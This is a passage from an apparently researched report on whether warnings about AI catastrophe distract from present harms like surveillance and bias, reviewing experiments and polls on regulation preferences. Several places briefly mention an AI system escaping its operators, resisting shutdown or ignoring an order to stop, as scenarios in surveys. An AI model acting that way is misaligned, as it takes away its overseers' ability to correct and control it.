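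Some early evidence supported the idea that one worry crowds out another. Grist (2010) described a study in which farmers in Argentina rated how much they worried about political, economic and climate risks, and then saw a climate forecast. According to *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), more worry about the climate went with less worry about politics. Grist also reported that when unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer residents picked the environment as the most important policy issue.

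The California result is weaker than it looks because it comes from a forced choice. The farmers gave ratings, so their answers are better evidence for the theory.

The Covid-19 pandemic offered a much bigger test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. People thought climate change was as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. If anything, people had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

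Attention to climate change, however, fell sharply. The share of UK tweets collected by Evensen and colleagues that included the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As Covid-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The paper concludes that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, the person most associated with the theory, co-wrote the paper, which provides some of the best evidence against it.

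Philosophers have applied the theory to AI without separating attention from worry. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that the *Terminator* films have made rogue AI so gripping that people may worry about it too much and about climate change too little. But the sentence they quote from Weber is about people's limited attention, and they measure neither attention nor worry. Climate change is also the only competing concern they discuss, so even if their argument is right, it doesn't show that people worry too little about surveillance for the same reason.

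People may eventually worry less about a risk if they stop paying attention to it. CU Boulder (2020) reported research in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth dealing with. Leaf Van Boven, the senior researcher, said that a risk seems less dangerous when people aren't paying attention to it. These findings are hard to reconcile with the pandemic surveys, unless climate change is a special case. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it might be, because it may have become a permanent worry for many people over the previous decade.

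If they are right, newer worries fade more easily. Fear of surveillance is old and familiar, which should help it survive a few months out of the news. Many people have probably never thought about a biased lending model, so concern about discrimination by AI might fade faster.

One worry can also increase another, which psychologists call affect generalisation. In *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, Sotis (2023) found signs of both this and crowding out in surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. Growing concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy, but growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment. Sotis describes a pyramid with economic worries at the base and environmental worries at the top, where they are easiest to displace. If worries about AI work in a similar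 way, fear of job loss may reduce concern about surveillance more than fear of rogue AI does.

Even war doesn't necessarily crowd out other fears. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of the least affected. The survey can't show that the war caused the difference, partly because it had no pre-war answers for comparison. People who give the top answer to one question may also tend to give it to the next.

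Support for policies may be easier to crowd out than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and co-authors in which mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. But an experiment in Germany by Rinscheid and Koos found no such drop in people's willingness to support climate action during the war in Ukraine.

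### What happened when people read about AI catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis in 2024 on 10,800 people, in three experiments with different participants. The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant read five headlines with short introductions, or nothing. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were about immediate risks and another's were about the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main ratings were:

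- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome, or to be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in Study 2 and used all three ratings in Study 3. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing.

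| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
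| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough for three or four to look significant by chance. An adjusted p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

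Six of the seven changes in the ratings of immediate risks are increases. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is significant after adjustment, and it is almost two-thirds as large as the rise for existential risks. Taken at face value, it means that worry about existential risks reinforces worry about immediate ones. But it comes from the question that Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust, and the effect was smaller and no longer significant when they repeated it. The headlines may also have only convinced people that AI is powerful. Someone who has just read that AI could end humanity will easily believe that it could also ruin a job application, without being any more upset about that.

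The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction, though it narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Perhaps bias and misinformation seem minor to people who have just read about extinction.

The drop did not recur in Study 3. The 95% confidence interval for that study, calculated from the published p-value, runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of 0.42. The two results differ too much for chance alone to be a likely explanation. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, which might matter. Each participant also rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind in Study 2, but all of the statements in Study 3. The control group in Study 3 therefore had several catastrophes to think about while rating bias and job loss, which could have hidden a contrast that the headlines would otherwise have produced.

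The same calculation on the ten-point scales gives intervals of about −0.1 to +0.4 for capability and −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood. Given Study 3's results, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely for any of the three ratings. This is good evidence against noticeable competition between the two worries in that sample, but it isn't precise enough to show whether they are independent or mildly reinforce each other.

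A weakness of the test is that the headlines did little to change people's views of existential risk either. In Study 3, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.31 on a ten-point scale, an increase that was not significant after adjustment. If a message barely increases one concern, it has little chance to crowd out another. A message that raised fear of catastrophe by two or three points would be a much tougher test.

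In Study 3, participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and that the immediate risks were more likely. They rated the impact of both about the same. It seems strange to rate human extinction as no more significant than biased decisions or job losses, but Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also gave very different harms almost equal importance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks, though strictly speaking these three ratings measure beliefs about AI, not worry.

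### Where the experiments stop short

Hoes and Gilardi name biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses as the immediate risks. They do not include surveillance, so their results are more informative about the discrimination framing than about the surveillance framing. Worry about surveillance might respond differently, because people who fear that an AI system could escape may want the government to watch data centres, developers and perhaps users more closely. They could become more tolerant of state surveillance while worrying just as much as before about bias.

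The article's regression results also cover only the existential headlines, so they don't show whether reading about present harms makes people worry less about catastrophe. Sotis's findings on the economy and the environment are a reason not to assume that the effect is the same in both directions. In FrameWorks' focus groups, examples of biased policing and health care did seem to move the conversation away from an AI takeover, although there was no control group.

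Another limitation is that the comparison group read nothing. In a newspaper, an article about extinction sometimes takes the place of one about facial recognition. A researcher could test the effect of this substitution by showing one group five headlines about present harms and another group three about present harms and two about catastrophe. The climate experiment by Genschel and co-authors is closer to that design. It compared a message about the climate alone with messages that brought in another crisis, and it did find a loss of support.

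Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people do online studies for pay. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but Prolific users may well know more about technology than the average voter. Participants also read the headlines only once. Years of coverage could have a larger effect than five headlines, or people could get used to it and stop reacting.

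The timing also matters, because in early 2024 an AI system escaping its operators was still speculation. After the summer 2026 incident that Engagious used in its script, a headline about loss of control could describe a real event and might take up more of a reader's worry.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes said the findings showed that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording is more careful than the article's title, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", and it is a fair description of the evidence because it leaves room for distraction in some circumstances.

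### How both worries can rise while one loses its place

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in Studies 1 and 2 to rank the harms, and measured whether they supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development. In Study 2 they measured support for AI policies as well. Their article concentrates on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, although competition between the two worries would most likely show up in the rankings.

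Suppose a hundred people rate their concern about surveillance and about loss of control from 0 to 10, then read a message about loss of control and rate both again.

| People | Surveillance, before → after | Loss of control, before → after | Greater concern, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 → 8 | 4 → 6 | Surveillance → surveillance |
| 30 | 6 → 7 | 5 → 8 | Surveillance → loss of control |
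| 30 | 5 → 6 | 7 → 8 | Loss of control → loss of control |
| Average of all 100 | 6.5 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 7.2 | |

After the warning about rogue AI, 60 people rated their concern about surveillance higher and nobody rated it lower, so the average rating rose by 0.6. But the share of people who put surveillance first fell from 70% to 40%. A newspaper could accurately report either that the warning made people more worried about surveillance or that it made fewer people put surveillance first.

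Which of these matters more depends on how many AI laws legislators have time to pass. Suppose people support a law against a harm once their concern about it reaches 6. The message then raises support for a law against surveillance from 70% to 100%. That helps campaigners against surveillance if legislators have time for more than one AI law, but hurts them if there is time for only one, because surveillance is no longer the top priority.

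Something similar happened during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues asked the people whose views on climate change had hardly changed whether climate change or Covid-19 was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% chose Covid-19 and 42% chose climate change, while for the world, 33% chose Covid-19 and 55% chose climate change. Covid-19 did not exist a year earlier, so a new threat had overtaken climate change for a large part of the sample without making climate change seem less serious.

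Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Barabas to argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions influence policy more than popular demand does. If so, a surveillance law with universal support could easily stall because it is nobody's top priority.

### Newspapers, legislatures and funders

The critics' claim about institutions needs different evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against the idea that individuals are distracted. It leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented social, political and environmental harms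 less visible.

The studies of Covid-19 make this version of the distraction hypothesis more plausible than the version about personal worry. Front pages and parliamentary timetables have limited room, and the share of tweets about the climate fell by more than half in a few months. But stories about AI causing extinction could replace stories about football rather than stories about biased AI, or lead an editor to hire an AI correspondent who also covers facial recognition.

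Policy in autumn 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, gives examples for both sides. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, privacy, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered harms to society such as threats to democracy and equality. The British organisers said other international bodies were already working on problems such as bias. Neither event shows what officials would have done if nobody had warned about extinction.

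Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument himself, has since said he was wrong. He thinks the fear about policy hasn't come true either, because campaigners for AI ethics and for AI safety have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to work together. To go beyond such examples, a researcher could count news stories, hearings and grants on each harm before and after a surge in coverage of existential risk. But the effect of that surge would be hard to separate from the effect of new AI products, which prompted stories about every kind of harm at once.

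### Do the same people hold both worries?

Many Americans must be worried about both surveillance and AI catastrophe. In YouGov's poll, 72% said they were concerned about political abuse of surveillance, and in Quinnipiac's, 73% said they were concerned about human survival. These figures add up to 145%, so if both are accurate for all adults, at least 45% of adults hold both concerns. YouGov asked about surveillance in general, not only surveillance that uses AI.

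That overlap is compatible with a positive correlation, a negative one or none. If the two concerns were independent, about 53% of people would hold both (0.72 × 0.73). A pollster has to ask the same people both questions to find out whether those who worry about one are more likely to worry about the other.

Worries about other threats tend to go together. Sisco and colleagues found that people who worried more about Covid-19 also worried more about climate change, and that seeing the two as connected didn't fully explain the link. Loss of control and present harms both come from AI, often built by the same companies, so they have more in common than a virus and the climate do, and concern probably spreads between them at least as easily. Some of any correlation would reflect general distrust, though.

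Open-ended questions are a poor way to test whether the two worries go together. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany, in which those who saw AI as a risk explained why in their own words. One group of answers covered losing control, autonomy or freedom, and another covered privacy, surveillance and misinformation. A respondent who gives only one reason will appear not to have the other worry, so the answers could suggest that the worries compete even if many people have both. Someone who says that AI will take away her freedom may also be talking about surveillance, but her answer would go in the group about losing control.

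### When present harms add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms and existential risk, which the distraction hypothesis treats as separate subjects, can be part of the same process. She contrasts a "decisive" existential risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

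Suppose a government uses facial recognition to identify the organisers of every protest, until few people dare to organise one. Suppose also that fake videos make voters doubt genuine evidence of corruption, and automated hiring shuts part of the population out of good jobs. A country could survive any one of these, but together they might leave it with no opposition, no trusted press and a large group of people with nothing to lose when a financial crisis or a war begins. If this happened in many countries at once, the damage might be permanent.

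For someone who accepts this account, a warning about existential risk can be a warning about surveillance, so the distraction hypothesis makes little sense. The hypothesis still applies to warnings about a sudden takeover, perhaps more strongly, because they could draw attention away from a slower route to the same disaster.

Most people probably don't yet think of one kind of risk as leading to the other. Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis, which looked for questions that people answered in similar ways, separated existential and immediate risks into two sets. This suggests that participants thought of them as different kinds of danger, though the two sets could still be related. A message explaining how one leads to the other might therefore be new to them, and it would be a fairer test of reinforcement than headlines that present the two separately.

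Such a message would do less to support the loss-of-control framing, because every AI system in the example, from the cameras to the hiring software, does what its owner wants.

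## Which regulations does each framing lead people to support?

The two framings suggest different rules, but majorities favour most of the rules that pollsters describe, whether they deal with bias, privacy or AI escaping control. Support varies more with how strict a rule is, what alternative the question offers and whether it mentions a drawback than with which risk the rule addresses. People who see AI as riskier want tighter limits on it, but none of these studies shows that surveillance messages lead people to support one set of rules and loss-of-control messages another.

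### The rules each framing suggests

The table matches the main rules to the dangers they address. It also shows who would gain power from each rule, since a person who fears the government may not want to strengthen it.

| Rule | Danger it mainly addresses | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for facial recognition | State surveillance | Judges, over the police |
| Ban on police facial recognition | State surveillance | No one, but the police lose a tool |
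| Limits on collecting personal data | Corporate surveillance | A regulator, over companies |
| Bias audits | Discrimination | Auditors or a regulator, over whoever uses the system |
| Liability for harm | Any harm with a victim who can sue | Courts and victims |
| Safety tests before release | Loss of control and misuse | Whoever runs the tests, often the government |
| Incident reports when an AI system goes wrong | Loss of control and misuse | The agency that receives them |
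| Off switch | Loss of control | Whoever can use it |

Some rules fit several framings. Liability could make a company more careful about bias, data leaks and runaway AI agents, although it is a poor remedy for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Human review also fits more than one framing. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. People could want human review because a reviewer might catch a biased decision, or because it would keep a person in charge.

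*Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026), a University of Maryland survey of 2,509 Americans in February, found similar support for rules against bias and rules for the most powerful systems. If support followed the framings, those levels should have differed noticeably. For AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, 78% favoured a government-designed test before release and 74% favoured government audits of systems already in use. The survey presented both as ways to protect data and prevent bias. A treaty regulating large-scale AI had 77% support, and a new federal AI agency had 80%.

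At least 55% must favour both the tests and the treaty on large-scale AI, so many people evidently don't choose between the two kinds of rule. But the questions included no arguments against the proposals, and almost nobody skipped a question or answered "don't know", so some respondents may have been expressing a general wish for regulation in all four answers.

Adding an opposing argument doesn't separate the framings much either. In *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of short statements. In one pair, 77% preferred human control with a dependable off switch, and 11% preferred giving AI more independence. In another, 73% preferred a statement that included strong rights over personal data, and 13% preferred regulating only after clear harm. A statement on holding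 companies responsible for harm got 72%. The gap between human control and data rights is smaller than the poll's 4.7-point margin of error, and each statement combined several ideas.

Support depends much more on how strict a rule is. In YouGov's June 2026 survey, 81% supported transparency about government use of AI, but only 43% supported a ban on police facial recognition, even though both rules address state surveillance.

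### Do people want different rules for policing and warfare?

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

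The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal.

| Area | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than technology firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | +12.1 | +0.6 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| Policing | +11.8 | +4.6 | +1.6 |
| Warfare | +13.7 | +3.4 | +5.0 |

Across all three areas, aiming for safety rather than innovation made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. This slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, people must have picked safety about 61% of the time.

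That preference is clear but far from unanimous. Inattention probably reduced it, since about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

The preference for safety hardly varied between areas. This suggests that people want caution even when they aren't thinking about weapons, and that police use of AI worries them about as much as its use at work. But the result may partly reflect the wording. "People's safety against AI harms" sounds appealing, and each respondent could decide which harms it covered. Someone thinking about police AI might have had wrongful arrests, loss of privacy, or nothing specific in mind.

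The preferred regulator varied by setting. People were almost evenly split between governments and technology firms for the workplace, but leaned towards governments for policing and warfare. They preferred government rules for policing even though the police are part of the government, and even after reading about facial recognition in public spaces, over-policing and violations of privacy. That is surprising if fear of state surveillance makes people want to keep government out of AI.

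However, their only alternative was to let technology firms regulate themselves. They could not choose a court or an independent watchdog. They also favoured government only slightly. In pairs where the regulator differed, people chose the government's rules for policing about 54% of the time.

The experiment is less informative about human control. The introduction to the warfare section described drones and missiles that can operate with little or no human oversight, and mentioned concerns about human responsibility, arms races and the laws of war. It did not mention the fear that AI will resist shutdown. The stronger preference for international rules makes sense for weapons, because a country that limits its own drones is still exposed to those of other countries. It would also make sense for loss of control, since an AI system could escape from a developer anywhere, but the experiment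 did not include that scenario.

### Why a comparison of areas is not a test of framings

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the features of the proposals but not the explanation of why AI is dangerous. Every respondent saw all three areas, and each introduction described benefits as well as risks. The study therefore had no group that read only about surveillance or only about uncontrolled AI, and no control group that read nothing. The areas also differ in ways that have little to do with framing. For example, people may prefer government rules for warfare simply because governments run armies.

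To test the framings, a researcher would change the message but keep the area, such as policing, the same. Half the respondents might read that police had used cameras to identify protesters, and the other half that a police AI system had ignored an order to stop. Both groups would then choose between the same proposals. These would have to include rules such as warrants, audits and off switches, because a choice between "safety" and "innovation" can't show which kind of safety rule people want.

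Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment randomised the order of the areas, so it gives a hint about the effect of reading about several dangers, though it was not designed to test this. The preference for government over technology firms was about 4 points stronger in the second area people saw than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. This implies a preference of only around half a point in the first area.

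Perhaps reading about AI in policing and then in warfare made the subject seem too serious to leave to companies. As they got used to the task, respondents may also have paid more attention to who would make the rules. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with the order, so they weren't simply becoming more decisive about everything. Either way, the preference for government seems easy to shift.

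### Why an off switch gets 86% and safety testing 59%

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June. The poll included eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Respondents chose between two approaches in five of them and said whether they supported or opposed a single proposal in the other three.

| Question | Favoured oversight | Opposed it or chose the alternative |
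|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
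| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

A majority favored oversight in all eight questions, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording. But the policy also changes from question to question, so the gap between 78% and 59% doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

The same voters also answered three questions in a different format, by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Of these voters, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

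The off switch drew much more support than government testing, but the comparison isn't fair because the questions were worded differently. The question on national security testing included critics' objections that it could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI development. The off-switch statement mentioned no objection, cost or authority, and it was open to acquiescence bias. The statement about Congress described the risk as serious before respondents were asked whether they agreed, and it left no separate answer for someone who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it.

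Two other comparisons give a rough idea of how much question format affects support. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 83% agreed that human operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and 77% chose the statement with an off switch over one that called for fewer controls on AI. Support was 6 points lower in the second format, although the rival statement was never likely to be popular. In YouGov's experiment on the European Convention on Human Rights, replacing a one-sided statement with a balanced choice lowered support by 18 points. An 18-point drop would put support for the off switch at 68%, within the range for federal oversight.

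The alternative offered can matter even more than the format. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The most likely explanation is that many voters see a ban as better than no regulation but worse than safety standards. Similarly, 69% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it, but some of them might have preferred a milder rule if the question had offered one.

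The full question wordings in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) also show which dangers voters had in mind. Several of the eight oversight questions mention cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Only the question offering a choice between standards and no regulation mentions AI evading human control, and it also mentions bioweapons. The results are therefore better evidence of support for rules against misuse than for rules against loss of control. None of the eight questions covers warrants, facial recognition or bias audits, so the poll can't show whether voters prefer safety rules to privacy rules.

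The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it also campaigns for regulation and wrote the questions itself. It says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. That is reassuring about the sample but not about the wording, which YouGov left unchanged.

### Privacy comes first when people choose where government should act

Anthropic asked its nearly 52,000 respondents how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas of AI. Privacy ranked highest, with 56% wanting the government to play more than a minimal role. Child safety followed at 52% and liability for harm at 49%. Overall, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI.

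This order differs from the order of people's worries. Job loss was the most common worry in the same survey, and fewer than half of respondents worried about surveillance, yet none of the top three areas for government action is about jobs. People may worry about losing work to AI without thinking the government could or should prevent it, much as participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups thought it was up to them to retrain. Privacy also has a familiar remedy, since most people have heard of data protection laws.

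Support for government action on privacy fits the corporate version of the surveillance framing better than the state version, because the target of such action is most naturally a company. Someone who wanted to stop the police from using facial recognition might have found the question confusing, because she wanted the government to do less.

Anthropic also asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, and let people choose three options. Holding companies legally liable came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%. Fewer people chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing AI development for safety (27%). Slowing down is the measure most closely tied to loss of control, but it was less popular than liability, which fits nearly every framing. People who didn't choose a slowdown don't necessarily oppose it.

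Expecting AI to harm privacy doesn't seem to make people wary of regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 American adults, in which 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. At least 37% must have given both answers. Only 8% said the government had done too much.

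### Does seeing more risk make people want stricter rules?

People who see more risk in AI are much more likely to want to slow it down or ban parts of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 Americans in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of mid-2023. It measured perceived risk with four statements, one about human extinction and the others about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations.

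They then looked at support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, and for stricter bans on AI smarter than humans, the data centres big enough to train it, and sentient AI. The table shows how many standard deviations support rose or fell when each attitude was one standard deviation higher and the others stayed the same.

| Attitude | Slowing AI down | Bans |
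|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government on AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No significant link |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk has by far the strongest link with support for both policies. However, the survey can't show that perceived risk causes this support, because someone who already wants a ban may look for reasons to call AI dangerous.

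The survey also can't show which danger leads people to support regulation. Three of the four statements are about harm in general, which could mean extinction, surveillance or losing a job. All of the policies concern AI development rather than how police or banks use AI. Bullock and colleagues mention bans on facial recognition as an example of strong regulation but didn't ask about them. The survey therefore shows that worried people favour limits on advanced AI, but not whether people who fear AI escaping control support different rules from people who fear surveillance.

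The link with trust in government is weaker than it looks in the table. Before any adjustments, people who trusted governments on AI were less supportive of slowing it down (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20). They also tended to trust AI companies and to see less risk. The link turns positive only when comparing people with similar views on companies, AI and risk. Even then, it shrinks to +0.08 for both policies when trust is measured with a single question. The larger figures in the table come from an index that also asks whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Support may therefore depend more on believing that governments can regulate AI than on trusting them.

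In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, seeing AI as a risk had a correlation of only 0.11 with agreeing that AI "requires regulation". In the AIMS survey, perceived risk had correlations of 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and 0.64 with support for bans. The samples and questions differ, but the most likely reason for the gap is that "regulation" can mean so many things that agreeing that AI needs it is a poor guide to how much people fear AI. An enthusiast who wants rules that make AI more reliable could agree that it requires regulation while opposing any slowdown.

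### When protection from AI gives the government more power

People who fear state surveillance have a reason to limit what the government can know and do, but many safety rules expand both. Officials who test a model's ability to hack get an early look at a tool that could also break into a journalist's phone. To make sure nobody is secretly training a dangerous system, they might monitor who buys advanced chips or rents large amounts of computing power. A voter who has just read about police tracking protesters could reasonably object to both the testing and the monitoring.

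The conflict can be avoided. Courts can enforce liability without new surveillance powers, and independent laboratories could run the tests. The same law could require tests and forbid officials to use what they learn for spying. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 69% supported protecting employees of AI companies who report safety problems. Such a rule gives the government information but little new authority over ordinary people.

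Who gains power from an off switch could depend on how it works. The AI Policy Institute describes controls at three levels: the specialised chips, the running model, and the data centre's power and network connections. The government might license the chips, while the developer could cut off access to the model and the data centre's operator could cut the power. People would presumably want whichever they fear less, the state or the company, to control the switch. The 86% who wanted a switch did not have to say who should control it.

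That omission matters because few people trust either side. In Anthropic's survey, Americans gave these answers about whom they trusted to make decisions on how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Trusted by |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Given these figures, many of the 62% who preferred government-led standards (against 24% for company-led ones) must distrust the government too, but distrust companies more. More than twice as many people trusted independent experts as trusted the government, but neither the AI Policy Institute's question nor Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included experts as an option. Fewer than half trusted even the experts, so having them set the standards wouldn't satisfy everyone.

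AI companies don't come last everywhere. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in government, though the question was about technology companies in general, not about who should decide the future of AI. The preference for government rules was stronger among people who trusted their government more and weaker among those who trusted technology companies more. Perceived risk mostly affected how much people preferred safety to innovation, and had less effect on whom they wanted as regulator. General worry about AI doesn't seem to clearly increase or decrease support for government regulation.

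The AI Policy Institute's questions come closest to raising the conflict. Four of them included the objection that the government would gain too much influence or control, and support ranged from 59% to 71%. Support was similar, from 55% to 70%, for four others that raised different objections, such as cost, harm to American competitiveness or influence for foreign governments. Mentioning government power evidently doesn't eliminate support for safety rules.

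This still isn't a test, because the policies differed and every respondent saw the same objection to each one. The objections were also about government control over companies and their products. Letting officials decide which chatbots people can buy is much less frightening than letting them read what people type into one.

Campaigners can also avoid the conflict by not mentioning it. The script that Engagious (2026) recommends begins with present harms, including loss of privacy, and later warns of people using AI to gain control over others. It ends with four rules: tests by the US Department of Energy, incident reports to the government, a kill switch and stronger export controls. None of them limits what the government may do with AI. A listener worried about state surveillance would hear her fear used to argue for giving a government department more to do. Many participants might not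 have minded, since they backed specific rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But Engagious didn't compare these rules with a version that also restrained the government.

None of these studies tests whether fear of state surveillance lowers support for safety rules that strengthen the government. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Half the respondents would read about police using AI to track protesters, and the rest would read nothing. Some people in each group would then be asked whether they support compulsory safety tests run by a government agency, and the others whether they support the same tests run by an independent laboratory.

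If there is a conflict, the warning would reduce support for the government's tests, and reduce support for the laboratory's tests less or not at all. With 2,000 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would probably detect a difference of about 6 points between the two effects. If it found one, campaigners who want both privacy and safety tests would have good reason to care who runs the tests.

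## What did polls show when one dispute joined surveillance and human control?

In February and March 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether the military could use the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Polls found that most Americans were worried about AI surveillance and that most wanted humans to decide when to kill. In one poll, at least half of adults must have given both answers. But no pollster published how often the same people gave both, and the dispute can't show whether either concern strengthened the other.

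### What Anthropic refused, and where the case stands

Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days.

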